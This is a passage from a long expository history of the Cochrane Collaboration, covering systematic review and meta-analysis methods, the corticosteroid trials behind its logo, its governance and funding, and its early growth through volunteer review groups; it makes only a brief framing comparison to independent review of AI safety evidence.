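# The Cochrane Collaboration: how an independent body for reviewing evidence was built, funded and disputed, and what AI safety can learn from it

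## What a systematic review is and how Cochrane is organised

Cochrane, whose legal name is The Cochrane Collaboration, is an international network of researchers, health professionals and patients that publishes systematic reviews of health care research. A systematic review finds, appraises and summarises all the research on one question, using methods set in advance. The network began in Oxford in 1993, according to Cochrane's *Our story*, and the World Health Organization now draws on its reviews when writing guidelines. Cochrane does not pay most of the people who write its reviews.

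Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs, so a body that judges those trials has to stay independent of them. Cochrane has tried to do this for three decades, not always successfully. Evidence on AI safety raises a similar problem, because much of it comes from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. Reviewers of that evidence need data, money and expertise, which those companies have plenty of.

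### The steps of a review

An expert who writes an ordinary review article chooses which studies to discuss, and readers cannot tell which ones the expert left out. Systematic reviewers give up most of that freedom in advance. They begin with a question narrow enough to answer, specifying the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter.

For example, babies born many weeks early often have lungs too immature to work properly, and many die. From the 1970s, doctors ran trials to test whether giving mothers corticosteroids, hormones that help the lungs mature faster, before the birth would help. The question for a review is whether, among women at risk of giving birth early, corticosteroids lead to fewer deaths among the babies than a placebo or no treatment.

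Next the authors publish a protocol, a plan for the review that sets out where they will search, which studies they will accept and which outcomes they will count. They publish it before starting the review because a reviewer who has already seen the results can usually find some outcome, or some subset of patients, for which a treatment looks good.

The search covers databases of journal articles, registers of trials and, where possible, unpublished work. Trials with striking results get published more easily, so searching only the famous journals would make most treatments look better than they are. Two people then check each study separately against the criteria in the protocol and settle their disagreements. They copy the numbers they need from each accepted study onto a standard form, ideally working separately again, because copying errors are common.

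The reviewers then assess the trials for bias. Most Cochrane reviews rely on randomised controlled trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, but these trials can still be flawed. The reviewers ask whether chance really decided who got the treatment, whether the doctors could guess the next assignment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported everything they had measured. In the 2020 update of the corticosteroid review, they also asked whether they could trust that each trial had taken place as described. The lead author, Fiona Stewart, explains in Cochrane's *Featured Review* that they wrote to the researchers behind doubtful trials and left a trial out of the analysis if they got no reply or the reply did not settle the doubt.

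Two steps remain, the pooling of the results and a rating of how certain they are. Both are easier to follow with real numbers.

### The seven trials in Cochrane's logo

Cochrane's logo depicts the corticosteroid trials in a simplified forest plot, the standard chart for showing several studies of the same question together. Each horizontal line stands for one trial, and its length shows how uncertain that trial's result is. The vertical line marks no difference between treatment and comparison. The diamond at the bottom is the combined result, and it lies clearly to the left of the vertical line, on the side of fewer deaths.

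*Forest Plots*, a teaching page from the University of Nottingham, notes that the plot shows seven trials. The death counts below come from rmeta, a free statistics package by Thomas Lumley that includes the data behind the logo as a worked example. The other columns are calculated from those counts using the formula given further down.

| Trial | Deaths with corticosteroids | Deaths without | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Weight |
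|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland | 36 of 532 | 60 of 538 | 0.58 (0.38 to 0.89) | 54% |
| Block | 1 of 69 | 5 of 61 | 0.16 (0.02 to 1.45) | 2% |
| Doran | 4 of 81 | 11 of 63 | 0.25 (0.07 to 0.81) | 7% |
| Gamsu | 14 of 131 | 20 of 137 | 0.70 (0.34 to 1.45) | 19% |
| Morrison | 3 of 67 | 7 of 59 | 0.35 (0.09 to 1.41) | 5% |
| Papageorgiou | 1 of 71 | 7 of 75 | 0.14 (0.02 to 1.16) | 2% |
| Taeusch | 8 of 56 | 10 of 71 | 1.02 (0.37 to 2.77) | 10% |
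| All seven | 67 of 1,007 | 120 of 1,004 | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.75) | |

The odds of death are the number of babies who died divided by the number who lived. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the other group, so 1 means no difference and anything below 1 means the odds of death were lower with corticosteroids. The 95% interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data.

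A doctor who read these trials one at a time could easily have concluded that the question was open. Only the Auckland and Doran trials were clear by themselves. In the other five, the interval includes 1, so the trial alone could not rule out that the treatment did nothing. In one of those five, the Taeusch trial, the babies did very slightly worse with treatment. But in the other six of the seven trials they did better, and combining all seven gives a much firmer answer.

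That method is meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies into one estimate. The most common version is inverse-variance weighting. Write $a$ and $b$ for the deaths and survivors in the treated group of a trial, and $c$ and $d$ for those in the comparison group. Each trial $i$ supplies an effect $y_i$, the natural logarithm of its odds ratio, and a variance $v_i$, which measures how much chance could have moved that effect:

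$$y_i = \ln\frac{a_i d_i}{b_i c_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{a_i}+\frac{1}{b_i}+\frac{1}{c_i}+\frac{1}{d_i}$$

The weight of a trial is one divided by its variance, and the pooled effect is the weighted average:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{v_i}, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

In the Auckland trial the variance is 1/36 + 1/496 + 1/60 + 1/478, or about 0.049, which gives a weight of 20.6. In the Block trial only one baby died in the treated group, so the variance is above 1 and the weight is only 0.8. Block's odds ratio of 0.16 shows a much larger effect than Auckland's 0.58, but it hardly moves the average. The seven weights add up to 37.9. The pooled log odds ratio is −0.60, with a standard error of 0.16. Converting it back to an odds ratio gives 0.55, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.75, so the odds of death were about 45% lower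 with treatment.

This calculation assumes that the treatment has the same true effect in every trial, which is a strong assumption when hospitals have different patients and use different doses. The usual alternative, a random-effects analysis, adds an estimate of the real variation between trials to every $v_i$. This makes the weights more equal, and Auckland's share drops from 54% to 44%. The pooled odds ratio becomes 0.53 and the interval widens to between 0.37 and 0.78. The choice of analysis makes little difference here, but it can determine the conclusion in other reviews.

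Neither version can correct for bad trials. The weights reflect only the precision of each result, so a large trial with a hidden flaw affects the average more than a small, sound one. Pooling small trials can also give a precise but wrong answer if those with disappointing results were never published.

### How certain the answer is, and how long it took to matter

For this reason Cochrane authors rate the certainty of the evidence for each main outcome, rather than for the review as a whole. Their system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised controlled trials starts at high. The authors lower the rating if the trials are open to bias, if their results disagree, if the patients or treatments differ from those in the question, if there are too few data, or if there are signs that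 studies are missing.

The corticosteroid review shows the difference. By 2020 it had grown to 27 trials with 11,272 women and 11,925 newborns, according to the NHS's *Antenatal corticosteroids for accelerating fetal lung maturation*. *Antenatal corticosteroids for women at risk of preterm birth* (2024), Barnsley Hospital's visual summary of the review, reports a high rating for the evidence on the babies and a moderate one for the evidence on the mothers. The wording about the mothers is therefore cautious, with the treatment "probably" making little or no difference to deaths and infections of the womb. Cochrane says in its plain-language summary that the trials could not settle which dose works best, or whether the treatment works differently for women expecting more than one baby.

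Stewart notes that the diamond would still be in the same place if someone drew the logo today. But before the 2020 update, the review had little evidence from poorer countries. A large trial organised by the World Health Organization helped to fill that gap.

Practice changed far more slowly than the evidence. Graham Liggins and Ross Howie published the Auckland trial in 1972. Patricia Crowley, an Irish obstetrician, published the first review of the trials in 1982, according to Evidently Cochrane, a Cochrane blog. The logo shows what a meta-analysis would have looked like that year. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend the treatment for nearly all women at risk of early delivery until 1994, when it estimated that fewer than one in five American mothers of very small premature babies were receiving it. In the 22 years after the first trial, some babies must have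 died whom the treatment would have saved. The lack of a review explains only part of the delay, since Crowley's had been in print for twelve of those years. Somebody also had to keep it up to date and get it to obstetricians, and no organisation existed to do that for medicine in general.

### The charity and its groups

Cochrane is now that organisation, with a charity at its centre. The charity is a company without shareholders, whose members each promise up to £10 towards its debts if it closes. It had 10,503 members at the end of 2024, down from 10,825 a year earlier, according to Cochrane's *Trustees’ Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. Its trustees form the Governing Board. Members elect a majority of the trustees, and at least six. The Board appoints the rest, including its chair. Trustees serve three-year terms, or two-year terms as chair, and after eight years must take a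 break of at least three. For the two elected seats that came up in October 2026, PIN Nominations' *Cochrane Governing Board Elections 2026* (2026) required each candidate to have the support of two members who did not work for the charity.

The Board delegates daily management to the chief executive, Karla Soares-Weiser, and responsibility for what Cochrane publishes to the Editor in Chief, Rupa Sarkar, according to Cochrane's *Central Executive Team*. Their paid staff include the Central Editorial Service, which has handled all new submissions since May 2024. Wiley publishes the reviews in the Cochrane Library, an online collection that also contains a register of trials, so new review teams don't have to start their searches from scratch.

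Most of the network lies outside the charity. Its groups sit in universities and hospitals, raise their own money and largely run themselves:

| Type of group | Main work | Number in 2024 | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Groups | Help authors with reviews in one area of health | 28 | 25 |
| Thematic Groups | Set priorities and develop reviews across a broad theme | 12 | 13 |
| Methods Groups | Advise on how to do reviews | 18 | 19 |
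| Fields | Promote the evidence for a type of patient or care | 12 | 11 |
| Geographic Groups | Train people and promote the reviews in one country or region | 133 in 55 countries | 141 in 60 countries |

The 2024 figures are from the trustees' report. The 2026 numbers of Geographic Groups and Fields are from Cochrane's *Geographic Groups Systems, and Functions* (2026), and the other 2026 figures are from the list of groups on Cochrane's website in November. Five Evidence Synthesis Units joined the network in September 2024. These teams produce reviews on many topics as governments and others need them.

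Cochrane estimates that its groups together raise £10 million to £15 million a year, mainly from governments and charities. None of this money passes through the central accounts. The treasurer told members at Cochrane's *Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025) that the charity's own income in 2024 was £10.5 million, of which 67% came from the Library. So the trustees control the name, the rules and the Library, but not the budgets of many of the people who do the work. A government can close a group by ending its funding, even if the trustees want to keep it.

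### Four kinds of independence

A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could bias a person's judgement of the evidence. The corticosteroid trials were an easy case because the treatment is cheap and few people stood to gain or lose much from the answer. They would have been a harder case if a company had held a patent on the drug and expected to earn billions from it.

Independence of funding means that nobody with a stake in the answer, such as a company whose drug is under review, pays for the work. Independence of authorship means that the people who choose the studies and write the conclusions don't work or consult for anyone with a stake, as they might even if a government funded the review. Independence of editing means that whoever decides what to publish neither has a stake nor answers to anyone who does. Otherwise, the company could press the editors to soften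 a finding or delay it until after a drug launch. Independence of access means that reviewers can get the data they need without the consent of a party with a stake. A review that met the other three conditions could still mislead if the company had run the trials and released only the results it liked.

Cochrane can write rules about its money, authors and editors. It has much less power over access to trial records, because other people run most of the trials and hold the records from them.

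## 1972 to 1993: from a register of childbirth trials to an international collaboration

Cochrane takes its name from Archie Cochrane, a Scottish epidemiologist who died five years before it began. He ran a research unit in Cardiff that studied disease across whole populations. As a prisoner of war he had tested yeast and vitamin C on fellow prisoners swollen by malnutrition, then managed to get yeast for the camp. In 1971 the Nuffield Provincial Hospitals Trust, a British charity, offered him £1,000 for a lecture and a short book on any subject he liked. He tried to resign that August because he had written so little, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Random reflections on the Cochrane half centenary* (2022). He had been distracted in part by a long quarrel with Margaret Thatcher, then education secretary, about privacy in one of his surveys.

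Cochrane finished the book, *Effectiveness and Efficiency*, and gave the lecture in March 1972. He asked why the public should pay for treatments that nobody had shown to prevent illness or change its course. He wanted health services to find out which treatments worked by running randomised controlled trials. He was fond of the National Health Service (NHS), and compared it to a favourite child with delinquent tendencies. Some readers at the time took the book mainly as an exposé of the service, according to *The Trouble with Medicine*, a 2026 conference paper.

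His best-known remark comes from a talk he gave in London in September 1978, published in Teeling-Smith and Wells's *Medicines for the year 2000* (1979). He had planned to rank the medical specialties by how much they used trials and how far they acted on the results, but gave up, mainly because the data were hard to get. He called it "a great criticism of our profession" that doctors had not organised a critical summary of all the relevant trials in each specialty and kept it up to date. He joked that his host, the Office of Health Economics, a research body close to the drug industry, might pay for the job.

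He awarded two prizes anyway, based on his own judgement, which he admitted was almost certainly biased. First prize went to the chest physicians who treated tuberculosis. They had tested every new drug and changed their treatment to match the findings, even though beating the disease would leave them without patients. Obstetricians got the wooden spoon, the British prize for coming last, because they had introduced ultrasound, electronic monitoring of the baby and induced labour without rigorously evaluating them.

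### The register in Oxford

Iain Chalmers was already at work on the obstetricians' trials. He had trained as a doctor in Britain in the 1960s, and it puzzled him that two doctors would give patients with the same condition completely different advice. Nobody had mentioned randomised trials during his medical education, according to *The doctors who proved that medical instinct was not enough* (Pearson, 2026). He read *Effectiveness and Efficiency* in 1973, and a year later he had a card file of trials in perinatal medicine, the care of mothers and babies around birth.

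By 1976 he and his collaborators planned to find as many of the trials as possible, pool the ones that addressed the same question, and update the results as new trials appeared. *Preparing and Updating Systematic Reviews of Randomized Controlled Trials of Health Care* (Chalmers, Enkin and Keirse, 1993) describes how long this took. The Milbank Memorial Fund, an American foundation, turned down Chalmers and Archie Cochrane in 1977. The World Health Organization provided a modest grant in 1978, using Swedish aid money. That year Chalmers also became the founding director of the National Perinatal Epidemiology Unit in Oxford, which had steady funding from the UK's Department of Health.

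The team spent much of the money on searching 60 journals by hand, starting with the volumes for 1950, because they did not trust MEDLINE, the main electronic index of medical articles. When they compared MEDLINE with their own register in 1985, MEDLINE searches found only about half of the trials. After more than five years' work they published a list of over 3,000 trials. They also wrote to 42,000 obstetricians and paediatricians to ask about unpublished trials, which they could find only if people were willing to report them, and still believed that they were missing many.

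Their first meta-analysis, published in 1979, covered four trials of ways to monitor the baby's heart during labour. Of about 2,000 babies, 13 had seizures after birth, too few in any single trial to show a difference. The combined results showed fewer seizures when staff monitored the heart continuously and could test the baby's blood than when they listened at intervals, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A new trial in Dublin, with almost seven times as many participants as the four combined, then confirmed the finding. This is good evidence that pooling can find real effects, since the prediction came before the trial, though it is only one case and Chalmers was also an investigator on the Dublin trial.

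### A textbook with four lists

In 1986 the team asked specialists to review all of the roughly 3,500 controlled trials in obstetrics. Chalmers edited the reviews with Murray Enkin, a Canadian obstetrician who spent a sabbatical year on the work, and Marc Keirse, an obstetrician at Leiden in the Netherlands. More than 100 people in 13 countries contributed. Each received a list of the relevant trials, copies of papers that were hard to find, and instructions for judging the quality of a trial and extracting its numbers.

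Many chapter authors found the work difficult. The worst failures usually came from very senior obstetricians, who sent in the kind of chapter they had always written, though Chalmers and colleagues blame themselves for not explaining properly what they wanted. Other authors handled the methods well but didn't understand the medicine. Some chapters went through ten or more drafts. Quite often the editors had to redo the review from scratch, and occasionally they paid for a manuscript and then dropped its author. The book reached its publisher about 18 months late.

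*Effective Care in Pregnancy and Childbirth* came out in 1989, in two volumes with 1,500 pages and a price of £225. A 400-page paperback summarised it for midwives, pregnant women and anyone else who could not afford it. Both ended with four lists of treatments:

- those that reduce the risk of a bad outcome
- those that look promising but need more testing
- those whose effects nobody knows
- those that doctors should abandon

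The last list was provocative because it covered things that obstetricians did every day. The editors rejected the routine cutting of the tissue around the vagina during delivery, limits on weight gain to prevent high blood pressure, and automatic caesareans for women who had already had one. The neglected treatments they endorsed included the corticosteroids in Cochrane's logo. They later estimated that tens of thousands of premature babies had gone without these drugs because the trials had been poorly reviewed, and that thousands had suffered and died unnecessarily. Research funders could use the third list to see where new trials were needed.

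Four years later, the editors reviewed their own book and reported that nobody had pointed out a major mistake. They said that no treatment they had recommended had turned out to be useless, and none they had rejected had come back into favour. New trials had settled some questions that the book left open. For example, there was now good evidence that taking folic acid helps women who have already had a baby with a spinal defect to avoid having another.

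### Reviews on floppy disks

The team could not add new trials to a printed book, so it also published the reviews electronically, in the Oxford Database of Perinatal Trials. *The origins, evolution, and future of The Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews* (Starr, Chalmers and colleagues, 2009) explains that the database kept the references, the authors' names and the numbers from every trial in separate files. The program assembled these into a review when a reader asked for one. Every review therefore had the same layout, and a reader who had learned to interpret one chart could interpret them all.

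The program also recalculated the pooled estimate as readers added trials one at a time, in order of date, quality or statistical power. With the corticosteroid trials, adding Gamsu to Auckland raises the odds ratio for death from 0.58 to 0.61, and adding the other five lowers it to 0.55. When an eighth trial appeared, somebody only had to type in four numbers to update the estimate.

From 1988, subscribers received a new diskette twice a year. About 30 reviewers maintained the reviews on it, each responsible for certain topics. The central team continued to search some 70 journals by hand and sent every reviewer a list of new trials to deal with. Patricia Crowley, who had written the 1982 review of corticosteroids, was responsible for that subject, so her review was now updated regularly, as it had not been before. The work was divided very unevenly, and by October 1992 Keirse alone had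 90 reviews to maintain.

Oxford University Press, which published the database, found it costly to maintain and dropped it in 1992. Few people bought electronic publications then, and no other publisher would take it on, although the reviews were in good order. The most likely candidate had been a project of the media owner Robert Maxwell, which ended after his death in 1991.

### Why the health service paid

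The books had impressed people who controlled much larger budgets. In 1991 the NHS appointed its first director of research and development, Michael Peckham, a former medical academic. Ministers agreed to raise spending on his programme towards 1.5% of the NHS budget. Peckham argued that a health service could not become cost-effective without research, and systematic reviews were a cheap way to get more out of existing research.

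In many countries, health costs had been rising faster than inflation since the 1970s. Officials hoped that reviews would identify unnecessary or harmful treatments, so that they could spend less without making patients worse off. Some also wanted support for refusing the doctors, companies and patient groups who lobbied them to pay for particular treatments. A minister can refuse more easily if an international body with strict methods has found that the treatment doesn't work.

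There was also evidence of the problem well beyond obstetrics. A 1992 study compared textbook advice on treating heart attacks with the trials then available. Experts had taken more than ten years to recommend some life-saving treatments, and had kept recommending other treatments after trials showed they were useless or harmful. Chalmers and his allies used the study heavily to promote their plans, according to *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, a history in the James Lind Library. Their editorial in the *British Medical Journal* that year opened with Archie Cochrane's reproach, as Clarke and Langhorne note in *Revisiting the Cochrane Collaboration* (2001).

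In February 1992 Peckham's programme agreed to fund "a Cochrane Centre" for an initial three years. According to *30 Years of the Cochrane Collaboration* (Chalmers, Gray and colleagues, 2023), the centre was meant to help people "in the UK and elsewhere" produce up-to-date reviews of trials in all of health care. Chalmers left the perinatal unit to run it, and it opened in Oxford that autumn. The grant was the first from a government for what became Cochrane. The organisation came to rely on UK money and lost it three decades later.

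Public funding kept the work independent of drug companies. The main funders that Chalmers, Enkin and Keirse list for the perinatal work are two government bodies, the World Health Organization, the Rockefeller Foundation and Oxford University Press. But a government that pays for health care also has a stake in the answers, because it saves money whenever a review finds that an expensive treatment is useless. This conflict of interest is milder than a company's, because a health service also loses money if it wrongly rejects a treatment that works. Corticosteroids showed this, since babies whose lungs fail need expensive intensive care. Still, the UK Cochrane Centre's funding did not meet the strictest test of independence, and it is hard to think of a large funder that would have met it.

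The NHS would not pay to distribute the reviews, partly because it was planning a separate centre at York to do that kind of work. So the team turned to a small company, Update Software, which reissued the perinatal reviews in April 1993 and sold more than 1,000 copies in the first year. Many went to midwives, who often had no access to a research library. Public money paid for much of the work of producing the reviews, but readers had to pay to see them, and this division has continued at Cochrane ever since.

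### Hostility from doctors and companies

When a health service saves money, doctors or companies often lose income. A review that finds a procedure useless can reduce the earnings of doctors who charge for each procedure. Many doctors also disliked being told that their own experience with patients was a poor guide. Chalmers had made little effort to placate them. In the first chapter of *Effective Care* he wrote that good research on medical practice is "basically anti-authoritarian".

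The book had a mixed reception. A commentator in the *British Journal of Obstetrics and Gynaecology* called it probably the most important book on obstetrics that century. A reviewer for another obstetrics journal thought its ideas were confused and hoped its price would keep trainees from reading it. Chalmers heard second-hand that one senior obstetrician had likened the editors to the Baader-Meinhof gang, a West German terrorist group.

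Drug companies and their trade associations began to organise against independent reviews in the early 1990s, as governments started to use them. They hired staff and consultants to attack individual reviews and the methods behind them. They also put pressure on the governments that used or paid for the reviews, and if that worked they had no need to influence the reviewers. Michigan's health commissioner said in 2001 that a drug company had threatened to move a factory out of the state if officials used reviews to refuse to pay for its products. After a review of an influenza drug, the chairman of Glaxo Wellcome reportedly threatened at Downing Street to take the company's research out of Britain.

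### The meeting of October 1993

The work on childbirth alone had taken more than a hundred people, and Chalmers and his colleagues had concluded that no single country could do the same for all of medicine. So the UK Cochrane Centre invited researchers to a two-day meeting in Oxford in October 1993. Chandler and Hopewell (2013), in *Cochrane methods*, count 77 people from nine countries, while Chalmers and colleagues (2023) put the number at about 80.

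The founders had far more to work with than most people starting an organisation. The card file of 1974 had become a register of thousands of trials, with a routine for finding new ones. People in a dozen countries had used the review method, and the editors knew from experience where authors went wrong. Update Software had released the first version of RevMan, a program for writing reviews, that July. The perinatal reviews covered a whole field of medicine and were already on sale, so anyone who doubted that the idea was practical could read them. The British government was paying for an office. This had all taken nearly twenty years, and almost all of it came before the organisation had a constitution, a board or members.

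The participants agreed to establish Cochrane as an independent, non-profit international organisation that would prepare reviews of the effects of health care, keep them up to date and make them easy to get. The perinatal team became its first Review Group and a testing ground for the others, although Chalmers, Enkin and Keirse did not expect them to develop in exactly the same way.

According to *Meta-analysis and The Cochrane Collaboration*, the statisticians held their own session in Oxford on how to pool results but could not agree on which methods were appropriate, so the new organisation began work with the question unresolved.

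## 1993 to 2003: how volunteer review groups produced the reviews

The perinatal team had kept all its reviews on one computer system in Oxford. Nobody had the money to run such a system for all of medicine, so after the meeting of October 1993 Cochrane let Review Groups form wherever people were keen to start one, and gave them all the same tools. Starr and colleagues sum up the attitude of the time as "Let a hundred flowers bloom". Clark and Ohlsson (2002), in *Evidence-Based Chiropractic Care*, counted 50 groups.

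### One review, from title to update

One of the new reviews in the first Cochrane Library issue of 2003 compared electric toothbrushes with manual ones. Mike Clarke, then chair of Cochrane's board (called the Steering Group), used it as an example in *Cochrane Collaboration*, the slides for a talk that March (Clarke 2003).

A review like this began when its authors registered a title with the Review Group for their subject, which checked that no other team had already taken the question. *Following 411 Cochrane Protocols to Completion* (Tricco, Brehaut and colleagues, 2008) lists title registration as the first of five steps, followed by the protocol, the review itself, its publication and its updates.

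The group sent the protocol to referees before publishing it in the Library. Patients could also comment on it through a network Cochrane had set up for them, according to Volmink, Siegfried and colleagues in *Research synthesis and dissemination as a bridge to knowledge management*. Criticism was easy to act on at this stage. If a referee pointed out that the toothbrush authors had forgotten to ask about damaged gums, the authors only had to add a line to the protocol.

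Then the authors looked for trials. They still could not rely on MEDLINE, and 50 groups reading the same journals by hand would have wasted years. So Cochrane's centres and Review Groups shared the searching and sent what they found to Update Software, which merged their lists with records from MEDLINE. The resulting register, now called the Cochrane Central Register of Controlled Trials, or CENTRAL, first became available to readers in April 1996. By mid-2002 it had 343,270 references, but fewer trials, because researchers often publish several articles about one trial. Clarke guessed that the 300,000 or so records of early 2001 represented perhaps 200,000 studies.

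The authors wrote the review in RevMan, which they could use for free. The program supplied the headings, calculated the meta-analysis and drew the forest plot, so one handbook and one kind of training course could serve both a dentist in Manchester and a psychiatrist in Melbourne. From 1999 the program also had a section for a short plain-language synopsis. According to the synopsis of the toothbrush review, brushes whose heads turn one way and then the other removed slightly more plaque than manual ones and were no more likely to injure the gums, but their long-term benefits were unclear.

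For years readers also got the numbers behind each chart, as they had with the perinatal database. Anyone with the CD-ROM could rerun an analysis, for example by switching from a fixed-effect to a random-effects model, and see whether the conclusion changed. Some statisticians objected that the average reader would not know which method suited the data. Very few readers reran analyses, and Cochrane later replaced the feature with static images and a downloadable data file.

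The finished draft went to the Review Group, whose editors decided whether it was good enough to publish. The group's staff then used a second program, ModMan, to bundle it with the group's other reviews, and sent the bundle to Update Software. The company combined the bundles from all the groups into one database, which it issued four times a year from 1997. Nobody at the centre edited the reviews before publication. This arrangement had already helped end talks with the American Association for the Advancement of Science about publishing the reviews in a new electronic journal. The association would have been legally responsible for material over which it had no editorial control.

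Work on a review was meant to continue after publication. In 1996 Update Software launched a "Comments and Criticisms" system, which let readers post objections on a website. Each group had a Criticism Editor, who passed the comment or a summary of it to the review's authors. They published the criticism with their reply when they next updated the review. The toothbrush review had received no comments by March 2003, when it was only a few weeks old.

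Readers could easily complain in public, but the authors and the group that had approved their work were the ones who answered. A reader who thought both were wrong had no obvious person to turn to. After Wiley took over the Library in 2003, the Steering Group decided to stop posting comments on the website, partly because checking each one against the house rules took work. Groups and authors still received the comments.

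The last step was updating the review. Cochrane's policy was that authors should reassess each review every two years and update it if necessary, or explain why they did so less often.

### Who was paid

Each Review Group paid its editorial staff from the grants it had raised. Authors almost never received direct payment for their work, according to *The Cochrane Collaboration* (Clarke and Wiffen, 2012), but many had support from elsewhere. Of the 372 protocols from 2000 and 2001 that Tricco and colleagues followed, 216 named a source of funding, nearly always a government body or a non-profit organisation. Many authors worked in universities and hospitals, so their employers probably bore some of the cost without deciding to support Cochrane.

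This made the authors fairly independent of Cochrane's managers, who could not threaten to stop their pay. The groups were less secure, because one funder mattered far more than the others. *The impact of Cochrane Systematic Reviews* counted 3,187 new and updated reviews between 2007 and 2011, and 47% came from the 20 groups that received money from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR).

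### Why people volunteered

Authors got their names on a review that doctors and guideline writers might use. They also kept the copyright, and Cochrane encouraged them to publish a version in an ordinary medical journal, where more of their colleagues would see it. This mattered to academics, whose careers depend on publications.

The contact author of each review received a free subscription to the database. Cochrane later tied this to maintenance by having the subscription expire two years after the review's latest update. The incentive was small, since only one member of the team got it. It must also have lost most of its value from 2002, when governments began to buy national licences that gave everyone in their countries free access. About 40% of the contact authors in Tricco's sample worked in the UK, which had one of the first national licences.

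Training was another attraction. By 2011 Cochrane's centres and their branches were running more than 135 training events a year in local languages (Grimshaw, Craig and colleagues, 2013, *The Cochrane Collaboration 20 years in*). The best direct evidence on motives comes from a later survey, *Publication barriers and facilitators of Cochrane authors in sub‐Saharan Africa*, of 60 people who had published reviews both with Cochrane and elsewhere. Of these, 84% were attracted to Cochrane by rigorous research and reviewing, 77% by its high impact factor (a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal), and 73% by good mentorship. The impact factor cannot have attracted the early volunteers, because Cochrane's database of reviews didn't have one until 2008.

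Relying on volunteers saved Cochrane a great deal of money, though it is hard to say how much because data on hours worked are scarce. *It takes longer than you think*, a survey of medical librarians, found that their tasks alone took an average of 26.9 hours per review, mostly for designing the search and adapting it to different databases. That figure covers systematic reviews in general and excludes the review authors' work. The typical protocol in Tricco's sample had three authors. If each spent 50 working days on a review, a number chosen only for illustration, 4,000 reviews would take 600,000 days, or about 2,700 years of full-time work. The true figure could easily be half or double that, but Cochrane could not have paid for the work in either case.

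### From a few dozen reviews to 4,000

The database had a few dozen full reviews when it first appeared in 1995. Clarke and Wiffen give later totals of 500 in 1999, 1,000 in 2001, 2,000 in 2004, 3,000 in 2007 and 4,000 in 2009. Oxman (2013) reports in *Helping people make well-informed decisions about health care* that the number of contributors grew from just over 4,000 in 1999 to more than 40,000 in 2013.

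The perinatal team's long head start gave it a large share of the early reviews. *Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) looked at all 377 reviews that were in the database in spring 1998, and a third came from the Pregnancy and Childbirth Group. The other groups had to find their trials, recruit authors and teach them the method before they could publish anything.

Even this growth left most of medicine uncovered. Mallett and Clarke examined the 989 complete reviews available in early 2001 and counted 9,778 included studies by hand, about ten per review. Clarke estimated that covering the existing trials would take at least 10,000 more reviews. Between 2001 and 2004 Cochrane added about 330 reviews a year. At that pace, 10,000 reviews would have taken about 30 years, and researchers were still starting new trials.

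### Topics followed enthusiasm

With so many reviews left to do, the order mattered, and volunteers largely chose it. Clarke and Wiffen, who both worked at the UK Cochrane Centre, write that authors' enthusiasm mainly determined which questions got a review. A minor treatment with a keen specialist could be reviewed at once, years before a common disease for which no one had volunteered.

The groups also reflected the interests of the people who had started them. In 2003 there were separate groups for back problems, musculoskeletal disorders and musculoskeletal injuries. In 2009 Starr and colleagues, who include one of Cochrane's founders, suggested that it might be time to reconsider how many groups were needed and to organise them on a better basis.

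Enthusiasm can also bias a review. Someone who gives up evenings and weekends to review a treatment may already believe in it, or may have built a career on it. Around 2000 Oxman listed ten challenges for Cochrane, and the second was to build on people's enthusiasm while minimising bias. Rules about company money don't address this problem. The published protocol helps, and so do referees who don't share the reviewer's enthusiasm.

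### Uneven editing and unfinished reviews

Each group edited in its own way. Starr and colleagues acknowledged "undesirable variation" between the groups, which had also wasted effort by developing separate procedures. In *Publication of reviews synthesizing child health evidence (PORSCHE)*, a later survey, review authors praised RevMan, the handbook and the support they had received, but complained that groups applied the standards differently. Some also pointed out that Cochrane wanted the search to be less than 12 months old, which was difficult given the time editors took, so slow editing could create more work for authors.

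Several teams have measured how long the reviews took. Tricco and colleagues followed their protocols until January 2008. Runjic, Behmen and colleagues (2019), in *Following Cochrane review protocols to completion 10 years later*, followed protocols from 2010. Andersen, Gülen and colleagues (2020), in *Half of Cochrane reviews were published more than 2 years after the protocol*, traced finished reviews back to their protocols. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, used the whole Library's records over 22 years.

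| Study | What it followed | Median time from protocol to review | Protocols without a review at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricco and colleagues | 372 protocols from 2000–2001 | 2.4 years | 19% |
| Runjic and colleagues | 576 protocols from 2010 | 2.8 years | 23% |
| Andersen and colleagues | 6,764 reviews from 1995–2019 | 2.0 years | Finished reviews only |
| Li and colleagues | 8,137 protocols from 2003–2024 | 2.1 years | 28% |

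The 28% figure overstates the failure rate because it includes recent protocols whose authors were still at work, and because some topics had more than one protocol. The first two studies are more reliable and suggest that volunteers failed to finish about one review in five within seven or eight years.

Two years is not obviously slow for careful work by people with other jobs. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* cites a 2017 analysis of 195 systematic reviews of all kinds, which took an average of 67 weeks to write and publish, though the two figures may not be measured from the same starting point. The variation in how long Cochrane reviews took is more worrying. Andersen and colleagues found that 19% came out within a year of the protocol and 11% took more than five years. The median for individual Review Groups ranged from 15 to 39 months, so an author's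 choice of subject could more than double the wait.

Tricco's sample included 71 reviews that Cochrane had not published, but editors had rejected only two of them. In seven cases the authors had run out of time or interest, and in four they had practical problems, such as a lead author who changed jobs. The largest group, 37 reviews, was still in the Library as active protocols. Authors or group staff described seven of the 71 as complete.

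Registering a title prevented duplication by reserving a question for one team. But if that team abandoned its protocol, the reservation could keep out others who would have finished the review. Groups could withdraw abandoned protocols but did so inconsistently, and setting firm deadlines for unpaid volunteers was awkward.

### Reviews left to age

Updating reviews was the hardest thing to get volunteers to do. A new review gives its authors a new publication, but an update often means repeating a long search to confirm what they have already written.

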